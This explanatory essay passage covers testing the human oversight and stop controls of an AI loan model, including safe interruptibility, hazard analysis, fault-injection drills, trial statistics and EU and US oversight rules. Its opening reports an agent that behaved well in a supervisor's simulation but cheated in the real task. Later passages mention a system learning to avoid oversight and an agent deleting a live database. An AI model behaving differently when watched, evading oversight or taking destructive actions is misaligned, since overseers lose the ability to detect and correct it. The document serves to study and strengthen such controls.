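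Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which a supervisor first simulated the agent's behaviour and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in simulation. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning produced one that tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. The Q-learning agent received less reward but was arguably safer, because its fault was obvious.

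### The assumptions behind safe interruptibility

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. These assumptions exclude irreversible accidents, which are often the reason for having an off switch. The proof also covers only long-run behavior, so it doesn't establish how an agent will behave after a week.

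The agent must sometimes ignore the button so that it can keep exploring. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the chance of ignoring a press after *t* steps is 1 ÷ log *t*, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Designers can lower that chance by multiplying it by a small constant, but then the agent explores more slowly wherever people often interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward correctly describes the task. They proved the weak version for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but left open whether every learning method could be made safe. Their definition also doesn't cover scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for by, for example, putting down what it is carrying. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point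 out that the definition does not extend naturally to several agents, which can learn from one another's interruptions. For example, a self-driving car might learn to keep away from another car that people often stop.

### Giving authority back

Before a corrected loan model makes decisions again, the bank should rerun the applications that went wrong to check that the fault is gone, and a sample of those the old model handled well to check for new faults. If the model passes, the bank can restore the model's permissions in stages and keep the previous version ready.

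A falling intervention rate may mean that a system is ready for more authority. In HIL-SERL's training, the rate fell to zero as the robots improved, and separate trials without human help confirmed the improvement. But the rate would also fall if the supervisor stopped paying attention or the system learned to avoid her oversight, so the bank still needs random checks.

*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to take over from a robot, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. This could save people a lot of time, but by the standard of Controllable AI, the second agent deserves no more trust than the one it corrects.

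Authority should also be tied to a particular version of a system, since a month of good decisions is weak evidence about a model that has kept learning. The bank could freeze each version, retrain on a schedule, and let a new version pay out loans only after it has performed well in testing.

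## Testing the controls and meeting the legal duty of oversight

The controls on the bank's loan model need their own tests, because a new version could do well on every test loan application and still fail to stop when someone presses the pause button. The European Union's AI Act will soon make these controls a legal matter too, since it treats software that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight.

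### Working out what to test

Without a method, testers mostly test for the faults they already expect. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produces a more systematic list of what to test. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. She then maps who or what sends each command, who or what receives it, and what information comes back. For each command, she asks how it could cause harm. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook gives four ways, which the table applies to two commands at the loan desk.

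| How the command is unsafe | Pausing payments | Resuming payments |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The credit feed freezes, but the officer sees a green light and does nothing | The feed works again, but nobody reopens the desk before the weekend |
| Given when it does harm | She pauses a healthy model on the day a customer has to pay for a house | She resumes while the feed is still frozen |
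| Too early, too late or out of order | She pauses after the nine o'clock payments have left | She resumes before staff have removed the bad loans from the queue |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The pause expires after 30 minutes, with the fault still there | Does not apply, because resuming is a single act |

Each of these is a test case. A tester who presses pause and checks only that the payments stop would miss the pause that expires. The Cruise taxi that stopped and then drove on had much the same fault.

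The analyst then looks for causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* goes through the parts of a control system, including the controller's rules for acting, her beliefs about what the system is doing, the sensors, the route her commands take, and the delays. If the officer fails to pause a faulty model, the alarm may have broken, or she may have seen twenty false alarms that week and assumed this was another. A command can also fail after someone gives it, as Summer Yue's stop messages did, and these causes need different tests.

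Losses can occur even when every part works as its designers intended. Suppose pausing the loan model marks each waiting payment as failed, and the payment system retries failed payments for 24 hours. Both designs are sensible, but when the officer resumes the service, all the bad loans go out. Testing the pause and the payment system separately would not reveal this problem.

STPA gives no probabilities, and the quality of its list depends on the quality of the map. The paper's own framework covers a simple arrangement of one controller and one process, and doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or controllers that are part human and part AI.

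### Causing faults and planting errors

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the controls catch it. The bank's engineers could give the model week-old credit histories, swap two columns of data, overload the queue or switch off the monitor. They should write down beforehand what ought to happen, because almost any outcome can look acceptable afterwards.

Most of these tests should run on a copy of the system. PocketOS's agent was doing a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database, so the copy must not hold working passwords for the live system. But a copy has different traffic and nobody depends on it, so some faults will show up only in the live system. Netflix tests its live system with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random while engineers are at work and can respond. A bank could begin more cautiously by submitting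 loan applications from invented people to its live system, with the payment system set never to pay out those loans.

Reviewers need a different test, in which somebody plants errors among their ordinary cases. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reports them. Anthropic's test of approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers worked in a similar way. At the loan desk, the payment system should block every planted application so that no money leaves the bank if the officer approves one.

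The test result depends on how often errors appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A bank that plants an error in every tenth application will therefore probably overestimate how well its officer catches errors. Planting one in 500 is more realistic but slower. If she reviews 1,000 applications a week, she will see only two planted errors in that time, and the bank will need 15 weeks to collect 30 results.

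Planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. To test whether the loan officer could catch the frozen feed, the planted error should be a loan based on last month's debts. A loan to an applicant aged 240 would only test whether she is paying attention.

### Rehearsing the whole chain

A control can be weak even when each of its parts works well separately. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of faults, the alert reaches an officer 90% of the time, the officer makes the right decision 90% of the time and the pause works 99% of the time. If these chances are independent, the bank stops about 76% of faults (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99), although no part fails more than 10% of the time.

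The bank can find this out with a drill that starts with a fault and ends when the last bad payment has been blocked. The ordinary staff should run it without help from the engineer who built the pause button, and some drills should be unannounced, at lunch or at night. After a handover, the supervisor can ask the officer what the model is still doing. If the officer thinks it has stopped approving loans when it has only stopped paying them out, the handover failed, even if she responded quickly.

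A restoration drill has to include finding the people who can do the restoration. That step delayed PocketOS's recovery, and a drill that started with the right engineer already at the keyboard would have missed the problem.

| What to measure | How to measure it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | Share of injected faults that raise an alarm | Easy faults push it up |
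| Time to regain control | Time from the start of the fault until no more harm is occurring | An average hides the slow cases |
| False stops | Stops without a fault, and the hours of service lost | It also falls if staff become afraid to press the button |
| Successful restorations | Share of rehearsals that bring back correct data within the time limit | The test database may be much smaller than the real one |

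Detection and false stops should be reported together, because a monitor that stopped the model every morning would never miss a fault. The share of drills that finish within the time limit is more useful than the average time. If 20 drills take a median of 25 minutes, but three take more than the hour the bank has before loans pay out, the bank lost control in 15% of them. With so few drills, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 34%.

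### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfect record can be weak evidence. If control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

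*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bank that wants to show a failure rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 473 in total. It can't discard the failed batch and start again, because repeated attempts make a clean batch likely by chance. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, a batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, so a tester who keeps running batches has an even chance of getting a clean one within 14 batches. The bank can start again after a real repair, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

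The trials also have to be independent and resemble the cases that matter. Freezing the same feed 300 times in one afternoon, with the same officer watching, is closer to one trial than to 300. A year in which nobody had to stop anything doesn't count as a trial.

Software can send 300 pause commands in a day, under different loads. Testing the officer 300 times, at one drill a week, would take almost six years. Evidence about people will therefore usually be much weaker than evidence about machinery, and a bank that needs failures below 1% should not rely solely on one person's response. Twenty drills without a failure are still useful, because they make it unlikely that she fails half the time.

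ISO/IEC's specification on controllability, TS 8200, is a guide to the same work. The detailed text is for sale, but the opening clauses are freely available. They state that the effectiveness of control can be tested, and recommend that testers check a system's transitions to its intended target states. According to the contents list, the chapter on testing covers verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation whether it does what people need. TS 8200 splits verification into functional testing, such as whether the pause works, and non-functional testing, which normally covers things like speed and behaviour under load. It also has a clause on retrospective validation and two annexes with sample documents for recording results.

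### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in its current form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. A provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

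The people assigned to oversight must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each suggests a test.

| What overseers must be able to do | A test at the loan desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Freeze the credit feed and see whether the officer notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong recommendations and compare her decisions with those she makes unaided |
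| Interpret the output correctly | Ask her what a 12% risk means and which facts the model never saw |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Have her reverse an approval, then check the payment system |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press the button with 40,000 applications in the queue |

Article 14 does not require a person to sign off on every decision, and a person on the loop could satisfy it. But the Article sets no response times or detection rates, so the bank can't tell from it whether 45 minutes is fast enough.

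The wording on automation bias is particularly weak, because an officer can be aware of the tendency and still follow bad recommendations. The experiments with radiologists and AI-trained doctors suggest that many people do. A warning on the screen might satisfy a literal reading of the wording, but only a test with wrong recommendations would show whether the warning works.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems cover areas such as data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 aims in particular at the risks that persist despite those requirements. Human overseers must therefore deal with the failures that better engineering didn't prevent, which are often the hardest to see.

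The vendor and the bank also have separate duties. The vendor of a loan model must supply a working stop button, while Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the button works but the bank's officer needs a manager's permission to press it, the vendor's tests will not detect the problem.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two officers who see the same "94% match" on the same screen may well make the same mistake, so each should judge the images before seeing the score or the other's answer. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or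 a refused entry.

### The new dates and the missing standard

These rules do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, recruitment and biometrics.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

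The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Machinery is now covered separately, through safety requirements that the European Commission must add to the machinery rules by August 2028.

If a vendor puts a loan model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling further units of the same model. Older systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working products, but it also gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged, including those with a poor stop button.

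The standards matter because the law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers. EN 18286 was the first to reach that status. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers who follow it are presumed to meet Article 17, on quality management. Meeting that article does not establish that anyone can stop the provider's product.

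The standard for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It separates reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously as three kinds of oversight. It also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. These are the right subjects to test, and a bank could start now.

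Until the European standards arrive, the available guidance lacks the same legal force. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has issued interim recommendations on oversight, and ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is an international draft. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the European standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, since these texts may determine what counts as enough oversight, and DIN sells the draft on oversight for at least €105.20.

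### The American rule for weapons

The AI Act leaves out systems used only for military purposes. The US Department of Defense revised its own policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

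The directive is more specific than Article 14 about what happens when control weakens. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications must not pick new targets by itself. The department also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate AI-enabled systems that show unintended behaviour.

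It also covers the operator's display, which must show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off, both of which the Patriot crew needed in 2003.

The testing rules are stricter too. Weapons must undergo realistic trials, including against opponents who adapt, and engineers must retest them after changes to make sure the safety features still work. Fraudsters also adapt, so a bank could usefully copy both rules. However, the directive is only internal policy. The department can waive the senior-level review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need, and outsiders cannot check the test results.

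### Oversight as an excuse

Some critics think oversight duties can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. For example, an agency that would struggle to defend using a risk score alone can answer that an official always makes the final decision.

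The evidence on automation bias and approval fatigue supports the first half of Green's argument. The second half is about politics and is harder to measure, but the incentive is real, because a signature takes little effort and shifts attention from whether the model should be in use to whether somebody looked at the result.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines do not let human involvement take a system out of the high-risk category. For example, a bank can't avoid the high-risk rules for its loan model by having an officer sign each decision.

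In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, a person who had little real control can be blamed, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot left a confused crew to deal with a problem that the aircraft's design had helped create.

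The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits her account. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator had been streaming a video, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had left her as almost the only safeguard, in a job that people are known to do badly, and should have received more of the blame.

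Neither criticism is a good reason to drop oversight duties altogether. Without one, a bank could remove the officer, the screen and the button to save money, and nobody would be able to stop the next frozen feed. Green's own alternative keeps a place for human oversight. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then put both to public review before adoption. The duty should therefore depend on test results, and three things are worth testing:

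- Authority. In a drill, can the officer stop the model without asking anyone, and does she suffer for it when the alarm turns out to be false?
- Time. Simple arithmetic can settle this. If one officer has to review 1,000 loans in an eight-hour day, she has 29 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a credit history. For alarms, the bank can compare the slowest drills with the hour it has, much as carmakers need to look beyond the average takeover time.
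- Competence. How many planted errors does she catch, and does she catch more than she would by chance or by following the model?

If the officer fails these tests, the bank should change the job or the system, because retraining her and still requiring her signature would leave customers no safer. The bank may have to slow the payments, add an automatic stop, limit the model to small loans or not use it at all.

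Keeping the results also makes it harder to blame her for a failure she had little control over. Suppose the alert failed to reach her in three of the last 20 drills and her manager chose not to fix it. If a real alert then fails to reach her and bad loans are paid out, the records will show that the manager knew about the fault and could have fixed it.
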